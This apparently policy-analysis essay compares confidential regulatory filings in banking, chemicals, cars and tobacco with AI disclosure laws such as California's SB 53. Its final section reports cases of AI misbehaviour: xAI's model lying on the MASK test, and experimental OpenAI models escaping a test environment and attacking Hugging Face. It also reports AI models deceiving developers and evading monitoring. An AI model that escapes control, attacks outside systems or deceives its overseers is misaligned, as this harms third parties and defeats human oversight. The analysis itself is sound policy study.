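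In September 2020, outsiders got to see some of the reports. BuzzFeed News' *The FinCEN Files By The (Very Big) Numbers* describes a leak of more than 2,100 of them, covering transactions worth over $2 trillion. BuzzFeed News shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which spent 16 months on the material with partners in 88 countries. Axios' *Leaked Treasury documents reveal how dirty money moves through global banking system* (2020) summarises the main finding, that JPMorgan, HSBC and three other global banks kept profiting from dangerous clients. DW explained that the banks had filed their reports after carrying out the transactions.

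The leak is poor evidence of how many reports go unread, because it contained less than 0.02 percent of the 12 million filed between 2011 and 2017, by ICIJ's count. Officials had also collected the documents at the request of law-enforcement agencies and congressional committees. The leak is better evidence that a bank could report a client and keep the client's business.

The duty to report changes what banks do internally. The 19 banks in the trade association's survey employed more than 14,000 people on money-laundering compliance. In 2017, these employees reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. The association later told FinCEN that each report takes 21.41 hours on average, ten times the official estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. But this work disciplines a bank only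 if it also leads the bank to turn criminals away. The law doesn't require a bank to close an account it has reported, but a bank that fails to report can face large penalties. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, on TD Bank and two smaller firms.

Banks therefore have good reason to report and less reason to give up a profitable client. The law firm King & Spalding says that unnecessary "defensive" reports flood regulators, much as Takáts's model predicts. Publicity had a more visible effect. According to the project's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, shares in JPMorgan and other big banks fell sharply after the leak, and governments around the world opened inquiries.

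American officials have since tried to reduce the paperwork. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators told banks that they need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, or separately review a customer after filing one. They described this as a clarification of existing rules. The guidance saves work, but an investigator who later asks why a bank did not file may find no written explanation. Bills in Congress would raise some of the reporting thresholds, including one from $5,000 to $10,000, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

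In 2026, FinCEN proposed to judge banks by how well their programmes work, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had measured success by "the volume of paperwork". The House Financial Services Committee (2026) objected that the proposal did not change the filing thresholds. *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve proposed in July to focus on "systemic" rather than "isolated" failings. A bank with less to fear from one missed report would have less reason to file defensively, but it might also look less carefully for suspicious activity. FinCEN's overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

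### Chemical companies' risk notices

DuPont paid its 2005 penalty for withholding substantial-risk notices, which companies must send the EPA within 30 days of learning of a chemical's danger. For decades, companies could often keep the chemical's name out of the public version by calling it confidential. In 2010 the EPA said it would start checking those claims, and it later posted the notices in ChemView, a searchable public database. The EPA added 481 notices to the database in 2017 and 569 in 2018.

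The EPA then almost stopped posting notices of substantial chemical risk. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) found that the agency had received at least 1,240 notices since January 2019 and posted one. The notices were still legally public, but by December 2021 people could see them immediately only by visiting the EPA's headquarters in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021).

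Two EPA scientists, who spoke anonymously, told The Intercept that the agency's own staff also had trouble finding the notices. The EPA had put them only in an internal database that was hard to search, not in the databases its risk assessors normally used. One of the scientists said the notices were "going into a black hole" and that nobody evaluated them. The EPA denied this, saying its staff promptly reviewed each one, but admitted that the database could be cumbersome.

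The EPA explained the gap by telling The Intercept that posting was a very manual process it could no longer afford, and Bloomberg Law that the employee who updated the website had retired. It had also moved some of the staff who entered the notices to a tool that lets companies track their applications for new chemicals, which employees called the "pizza tracker". The EPA said it had not shifted money specifically from the notices to the tool. Publication resumed after Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that represents whistleblowers, sued for the records. The group said the notices had by then been out of public view for three years.

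The EPA could overlook notices even when they were on the website. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent the agency 16 notices about GenX, the chemical it had introduced to replace PFOA. They described animal studies that had found cancer and reproductive problems. When The Intercept reported on the notices in 2016, the EPA appeared to be unaware of them. An agency employee said many such notices "just get filed away". In 2019, The Intercept's reporters used ChemView to find notices on 40 more chemicals in the same family, all of which the EPA had allowed onto the market.

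In October 2021 the EPA published assessments that found GenX very toxic, based largely on studies DuPont had submitted years earlier. In the meantime, the chemical had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

DuPont sent the first GenX notice the year after its PFOA settlement, so the penalty may have made it more willing to report. But reporting did not stop it from releasing the chemical. A company that has filed its notice no longer risks a penalty for failing to report, and if nobody responds, it can continue the activity it reported.

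The gap in posting was also an accidental test of whether companies report less when the public can't easily read what they send. The 1,240 notices average roughly 440 a year, not far below the numbers posted in 2017 and 2018, which suggests that reporting did not collapse. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures count notices posted rather than received. Nobody has measured whether companies handled chemicals less carefully during the gap.

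### Carmakers' early-warning data and the GM ignition switch

Honda's incomplete filings were part of NHTSA's early-warning system, which requires carmakers to report deaths and injuries, along with counts of property damage, warranty claims, customer complaints and reports from the field, such as those from dealers. NHTSA publishes the figures on deaths, injuries and property damage but keeps most of the rest confidential.

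General Motors filed these reports throughout the years it sold cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. Starting in February 2014, GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States over the defect. By June 2015 investigators had linked it to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries, and The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* reports at least 124 deaths.

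After the recalls, the Secretary of Transportation asked the department's inspector general to find out what NHTSA had known. The resulting audit, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015), reports that NHTSA had received some early-warning data and complaints about the switch more than a decade before the audit, and that by 2007 it had information indicating that the defect had contributed to fatal crashes. NHTSA officials read some of the information they had but drew the wrong conclusion. According to the audit, staff noticed that airbags in GM cars were failing to inflate and considered this a possible safety problem, but decided not to investigate.

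The form of the reports made this more likely. Carmakers sorted problems into 24 broad categories. Different carmakers often put similar problems in different categories, according to The National Law Review. An analyst looking at a count of airbag complaints would have no reason to connect it with a count of stalled engines. The agency also lacked good procedures for checking that the data were complete. It had four analysts for early-warning data, eight people screening for defects and 16 investigators, according to Automotive Fleet.

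All this drew wide attention only after the recalls, although outsiders had complained before. *Inspector Agrees with SRS* (2015), published in The Safety Record, the newsletter of a private safety-research firm, welcomed the audit as official confirmation of faults the newsletter had described for years, including the agency's secrecy. The inspector general had also examined the defects office in 2011 and made ten recommendations. NHTSA had acted on nine of them by May 2013, when the deaths had not yet prompted a recall. Officials accepted all 17 recommendations in the 2015 audit, but in October 2016 the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee was still asking the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) which ones the agency had carried out.

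Filing reports did not lead GM to fix the switch. A manager had little reason to fear a quarterly count if the agency could not tell which part had failed.

### The ingredients of cigarettes

A 1984 law required cigarette manufacturers to give the Department of Health and Human Services an annual list of everything they added to tobacco, starting at the end of 1986. The law did not require them to report quantities, and companies could file as a group. A notice from the department's Office on Smoking and Health specified that the list should give each ingredient's chemical name and registry number but should not identify the company or the brand.

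Under *15 USC 1335a*, the department had to treat the lists as trade secrets and show them only to authorised officials, although it could not withhold them from a congressional committee. It could report to Congress on any ingredient that it judged a risk to smokers' health, but it could do little else because Congress had explicitly excluded tobacco from several consumer-safety laws.

It is therefore unclear whether officials neglected the lists. They may have studied them carefully and found that they could not assess a chemical without knowing how much of it a cigarette contained, or they may have left them unread. Either way, seven years of filings led to no restriction on any ingredient.

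In spring 1994 someone leaked part of the list to the press. Lawyers for six manufacturers then released all 599 ingredients. In a statement in the Winston-Salem Chronicle (1994), Philip Morris complained of an "unauthorized release" and said that all the ingredients it used were common foods or had the Food and Drug Administration's approval as food additives. But smokers burn these ingredients, and some substances that are safe to eat may form carcinogens when heated.

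Publication of the list let scientists see for the first time which chemicals to examine. Smokers still could not learn from it what was in their own brand, so no company stood to lose customers to a rival with a cleaner recipe. An EPA chemical database now includes 456 of the ingredients, which the agency took from Wikipedia.

There is no good evidence that the duty to file changed what manufacturers put in cigarettes. The lists were confidential, combined and without quantities, and no official could order a change, so none of the four channels was likely to work. Compiling the lists may have taught a company something about its own recipes, but manufacturers must already have known what they were buying.

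### How the problems came to light

Outsiders exposed the neglect of the chemical notices, and a leak started the public argument over banks' reports, but both depended on people inside the government. EPA scientists told a reporter what had happened to the notices, and a whistleblower gave the bank reports to BuzzFeed News. A government auditor produced the most thorough account of carmakers' reports, after more than a hundred people had died. GAO's audits of banks' reports also began with questions from members of Congress rather than from people who read the reports.

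While the EPA was posting the chemical notices, reporters used them to find dangerous chemicals that the agency seemed to have overlooked. After the posting stopped, they needed a source inside the agency to do this. But finding a danger is not enough to remove it. The EPA did not publish its GenX assessments until five years after The Intercept's first article.

The filings were useful years later only if they contained enough detail for an outsider to connect them with a particular product or person. DuPont's notices contained test results for a particular chemical, which the EPA could still use 15 years later. The bank reports named customers and described their payments, so journalists could trace the money. Carmakers reported in broad categories that obscured the GM defect. A scientist could use a list of 599 chemicals, with no brands or amounts, to decide what to study but not to identify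 who was at risk.

In three of the cases, firms reported a danger, or data that pointed to one, and carried on. That counts against the idea that filing alone is enough to restrain a firm. But the cases have no comparison groups, and they leave out the firms that stopped after writing their reports.

### Systems that leave no scandal

Like enforcement records, these cases came to light because something went wrong, and journalists don't cover confidential systems that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agencies run 100 such systems and neglect ten, and that half of the neglected ones cause a scandal. Anyone who studies the scandals will find five systems, all neglected, and may conclude that neglect is normal when it affects one in ten. They could also underestimate neglect, because the scandals would look the same if agencies neglected 60 systems and only five came to light. Surveys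 and audits that count how often officials open reports are better evidence, so GAO's figures are more useful than the leaked bank files for judging how much officials use the reports.

The best-known confidential reporting system with a good reputation is in aviation. In December 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, that airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report near-misses and mistakes.

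The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, runs it. The FAA gives reporters limited immunity from penalties. NASA's staff analyse the reports and send warnings and lessons back to the industry, so confidentiality protects the reporter without hiding the danger. The system had received almost 580,000 reports by the early 2000s. NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes similar programmes that airlines have since set up. *Voluntary Reporting Programs* (Sherry and Philbrick, 2003), a review for the railway regulator, even states that corrective action followed every voluntary report in aviation.

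The system shows that people will tell the government about their own errors if they risk little by doing so and someone responds, which fits Kaplow and Shavell's model. It is less helpful on mandated disclosure because reporting is voluntary and the people who report are mostly employees, such as pilots, whose own lives are often at stake. Their incentives are quite different from those of a firm with profits to protect, such as a carmaker hiding a defect.

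Its effect on safety is also hard to measure. NASA counts it as one of 185 sources of information that the FAA and the industry use to find and reduce risks, which makes it difficult to credit with any particular improvement. Accidents are too rare to reveal the effect of a single programme quickly. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that analysts have therefore turned to more frequent events, such as bird strikes, to look for changes in safety sooner.

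## AI disclosure laws: what outsiders can read and what stays confidential

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required AI developers to publish some of their safety documents and to report dangerous incidents to the state in confidence. These reports resemble the confidential ones pilots file about near-misses, except that developers must file them, get no immunity for doing so, and may lose money if an official takes one seriously.

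### What developers must file in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large.

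The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

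| Filing | Who files it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Permanently online, with a review at least once a year | Anyone |
| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | Before or at release | Anyone |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | The Office of Emergency Services and public bodies it informs |
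| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Staff of that office who need to know |

A company's framework describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. The law sets no standards for these practices, but the company must comply with whatever it publishes. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The toxic-chemical laws of the 1990s also let firms choose their methods, but Massachusetts factories kept their plans on site. An AI company's framework is public, so anyone can compare it with what the company later does.

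The incident reports cover only four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. In the first, someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) and causes death or injury. In the second, the developer loses control of a model, with the same result. In the third, a catastrophic risk materialises. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

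Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that in the law's first year models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A company would have to report such a break-in only if it also fitted one of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident.

The internal-use summaries cover models that a company uses in its own work, sometimes long before release. Transparency reports cover only models that a company releases, so the summary may be the only filing about the risks of a model it keeps in-house. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports. No provision requires it to review the summaries, though officials may well read them.

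A company must summarise "any assessment" of risks from internal use, so if it assesses nothing, it has nothing to send. Its framework must describe how it assesses and manages these risks, and failing to follow the framework is a violation. But the company decides how much to promise in it. Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to make a firm liable for failing to look for problems, which works here only as far as the framework commits the firm to looking.

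### How the bill changed before it passed

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. Lawmakers instead required companies to send the state confidential summaries of the assessments. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and allowed a defence for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

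In a December 2025 investigation, the San Francisco Public Press reported that many of the changes appeared between 2 and 5 September, but it could not establish who had asked for them. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, was stricter. It would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote in response, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In a passage that the Assembly committee quotes, the report cited the tobacco industry's concealment of its own research to argue that policymakers and external experts should both have access to what AI companies know about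 their models' risks.

SB 53 follows that advice for released models. For internal use, it gives the information to a few officials but no external experts. That may not be enough. In the advising experts' own example, the government held confidential lists of cigarette ingredients for seven years without restricting any ingredient.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July. Under both laws, as under California's, developers publish safety frameworks but report incidents and internal-use risks in confidence. New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois's will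 take effect the same day, although its audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
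| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, gives officials more control over the internal-use summaries than California does. Developers must submit them every three months unless the new office agrees to another schedule. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Large developers pay the office's running costs, which should make it more likely that someone has time to read what they send.

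The New York law also appears to cite the wrong section. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone could argue that the exemption does not cover them, though the law elsewhere requires the office to receive them in confidence and protect them.

In Illinois, incident reports go directly to the official who can sue (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Illinois is also the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

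In the European Union, officials receive more detail than the public. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models send the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks, a detailed report on each model, and reports of serious incidents. They publish summaries of the frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

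The code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and from August 2026 it allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand documents and test models, so it can check the claims in a confidential report.

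Federal action could change the American rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI rules, according to the San Francisco Public Press. California and New York also let developers follow an approved federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so its office might no longer see the reports.

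### Enforcement without a clear path to court

Developers send their confidential SB 53 filings to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the filing portal. The law lets the office share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The sharing provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, and under a separate provision the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

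If an official reads a summary and suspects it is false, the law does not clearly authorise the official to send it to the Attorney General, but does not forbid it either. The Attorney General could demand the document in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

The office may also be unable to act on an accurate report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. A company could therefore report a serious danger accurately and carry on, provided its own framework allowed this. DuPont similarly carried on with GenX after telling the EPA about its animal studies.

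*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This problem is less serious for the public documents, since outside readers prompted many of the improvements that other disclosure rules produced. But journalists can't check a confidential summary unless someone leaks it. The office seems to be acquiring expertise, as Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

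The $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. If, for example, an honest report would force a company to delay a model at a cost of $50 million, the penalty would not stop the company from lying even if it was certain to be caught. The Attorney General might treat a lie repeated in several summaries as several violations, but it would take 50 violations for the penalties to equal what the company saved by lying.

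### Liability after a catastrophe

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. The ban should cover a confidential summary, since it is not limited to published statements. It applies even if nobody relied on the statement. A company has a defence if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This defence may be hard to disprove because experts disagree about how dangerous a model is and how to assess the danger.

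Injured people cannot collect SB 53's penalties. New York's law and, according to BillTrack50, Illinois's both state that they create no private right to sue. But SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so victims could still sue for negligence and ask for the company's copies of its filings. A summary that described the danger months before the harm would be strong evidence that the company knew, even if no official had read it. The published framework could show which precautions the company had promised.

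Under SB 53, a company that redacts a public document must keep the full version for five years. Five years would have been too short for DuPont's neighbours, who learned about PFOA decades late. But SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or injures dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property. Investigators would probably notice such an incident quickly and know which company's files to search.

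The size of such a disaster also limits deterrence. If $20 billion in damages would bankrupt the company, its owners lose no more from a disaster that causes $200 billion. Liability therefore gives them too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, however good the evidence in the filing is.

### What reaches readers outside and managers inside

From January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries, so outsiders may not learn how many the office received. New York's annual report, which starts in 2028, could cover more because it may include anything that state's office considers relevant to the safety of frontier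 models.

Investors and campaigners can't use anonymous totals to put pressure on a particular company. Because the law covers so few developers, a detailed description could also reveal whose model was involved, which gives the office a reason to be vague. The yearly reports may help legislators decide whether the law needs changing, but they are unlikely to discipline any one firm.

Company staff still have to compile the internal-use summary. Doing so could lead them to notice a risk, though they must already have assessed it to have something to summarise. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires executives to certify annual reports, SB 53 does not require an executive to certify the summary. The safety team could therefore send it to the state without anyone able to stop a project seeing it.

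Large developers must also give employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the law, and must share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. Directors who have received a written warning will find it harder to say later that they knew nothing. Arlen's proposal to strengthen directors' duty to acquire information rests on a similar idea.

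### Employees who know that a filing is false

An employee can make an unread filing matter by telling the Attorney General that it is false. California already protected employees who told the authorities about what they reasonably believed was a violation of the law. Because SB 53 makes misleading statements and missing incident reports unlawful, the Institute for Law & AI concludes that this protection now covers all employees who report them. But employees have to know what the company told the state, and the law does not require the company to show them its filings.

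SB 53 also protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if nobody has broken the law. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to be sure that a danger was serious enough. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe it, which is easier to show than a correct prediction, but an employee who is unsure whether an accident would be large enough to count as catastrophic may still prefer to say nothing.

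Contractors have no such protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. Employees can also sue. The Institute for Law & AI expects that those who win could recover damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages and predicts long, expensive litigation.

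Some supporters of the bill preferred narrower protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people could claim whistleblower status, some would use it unfairly and expose trade secrets. New York instead relies on an existing law that protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and that law has no 50-victim threshold. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's protection also covers contractors.

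### Arguments for confidentiality

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify limits on public access to official records. The Legislature cited safety, finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten the public or compromise the response to an incident. Others could learn what to try from a report on how someone persuaded a model to help with a pathogen or how a model evaded its monitoring.

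The finding does not cover trade secrets, which matter to the companies. A summary might describe a model that rivals do not know exists. Investors seem to have had a similar worry when the EU decided to publish multinationals' tax reports.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, provided that it reduces what they expect to lose by being honest more than what they expect to lose by lying. Like NASA, which runs the pilots' reporting system, the Office of Emergency Services cannot fine the people who report to it. It is unclear whether the office can pass on the internal-use summaries, and this uncertainty weakens enforcement but could also make companies more candid.

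The bigger difference is that NASA warns the whole industry about what it learns, so pilots have some reason to think that an honest report will prevent a crash. SB 53 doesn't require the office to warn other companies about what it learns from the summaries. If one company finds that a model can defeat a common safeguard, the others may not hear of it.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* similarly presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Confidential filings can provide that evidence only if officials study them. A legislature could later use the lessons to write stricter rules.

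### Redaction, delay and auditors

The internal-use summaries could instead be published with the sensitive parts removed. SB 53 already lets companies redact public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments for released models under this rule, and those assessments cover the same weapons and cyberattacks. Hazardous detail alone therefore doesn't explain why the internal-use summaries need to be completely secret.

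A better argument is that even a heavily redacted summary would reveal that an unreleased model exists and is powerful enough to worry about. Companies could also redact too much. Some multinationals left figures out of their public tax reports in Romania, which suggests that some AI companies would over-redact too, and readers can't judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing the missing text.

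Publishing the summaries after a year or two would partly answer the commercial objection, because companies replace their models quickly. The American audit regulator uses a similar delay to make accounting firms fix their faults. Managers who expected the summaries to be read eventually might behave better in the meantime, though outsiders could not correct a mistake while the model was still in use. Some details, such as how to make a weapon, would never be safe to publish. Neither California nor New York provides for delayed publication.

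Independent auditors could read the confidential material without publishing it. Illinois has chosen this approach, but AI developers will hire the auditors themselves, as Enron hired Arthur Andersen. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework could also approve a company whose framework promises very little.

California has taken smaller steps toward independent audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates a voluntary class of government-approved auditors and another that requires AI auditors to register from 2029. A court may treat an audit under the first law as relevant to a company's liability but not conclusive. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend whether independent verification should become compulsory.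 If verification becomes compulsory and auditors have to check the internal-use summaries against the company's own records, at least one person will be required to read each summary.

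## The first year of AI disclosure laws: who found the problems

The confidential reports that developers sent California in 2026 have not been released, so nobody outside the government can judge what they achieved. The effects of the public documents are easier to trace. A watchdog group compared OpenAI's safety framework with its reports on new models and accused the company of breaking SB 53. After OpenAI's experimental models attacked another company in July, the state compared OpenAI's public assurances with what had happened and sued OpenAI.

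### Promises and model reports

The Midas Project is a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and checks whether the companies follow them. It first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, days after the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the model was OpenAI's first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own system for rating dangerous capabilities. The framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

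OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it had no definitive test for this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking, Gallagher points to a conflict within OpenAI's safety report. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. No independent body could settle the argument before the release.

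In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. The Midas Project compared this framework with OpenAI's next three model reports, which covered a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It alleged that OpenAI had promised to give each model a "risk tier" in four categories but had published none of these tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

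The allegation is stronger for some categories than for others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three tiers for each of three categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes none for the fourth category, harmful manipulation. OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, which is not quite a promise to publish a tier. For cyberattacks, readers got similar information from OpenAI's rating of Astra as "critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

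The missing loss-of-control tier is harder to excuse. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so readers had no substitute for the tier. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, but it also says in the newer framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe this kind of harm would be. Outside readers can't tell whether OpenAI made such an estimate for these models and left it out of the reports, or didn't make one.

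OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It did not explain why the tiers were missing.

No SB 53 case over either accusation had become public by early December 2026. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If a court counted each of the three later reports as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, about $4 for every $1 million of the $730 billion OpenAI valuation that Gallagher cites. The publicity may have cost OpenAI more than that, but there is no estimate of how much.

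### Other companies' frameworks

Gallagher describes similar disputes at other companies. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

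Google's case shows that an outsider may need more than the company's safety documents. In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on one difficult test, up from 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. This published score, rather than a safety filing, made the Midas Project suspicious. When the group asked for new risk evaluations, Google answered that the update ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations covered it. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to the group that users had already been using a new model.

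A company can also avoid such accusations by promising less. Anthropic had a detailed voluntary policy that set out which safeguards it would adopt as its models became more capable. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate, much thinner document to comply with the law. Gallagher writes that this document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI also keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary one. Two companies' choices don't measure the law's effect, but they are what one would expect if the law prohibits breaking public promises but still allows vague ones.

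Detailed promises can also affect how a company measures risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could force the company to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Arlen and Kraakman's model predicts a similar reluctance to look for problems.

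### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their testing environment and, over about two and a half days, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's testing, according to KQED. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the lawsuit the California Attorney General's Office filed in November. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had already escaped.

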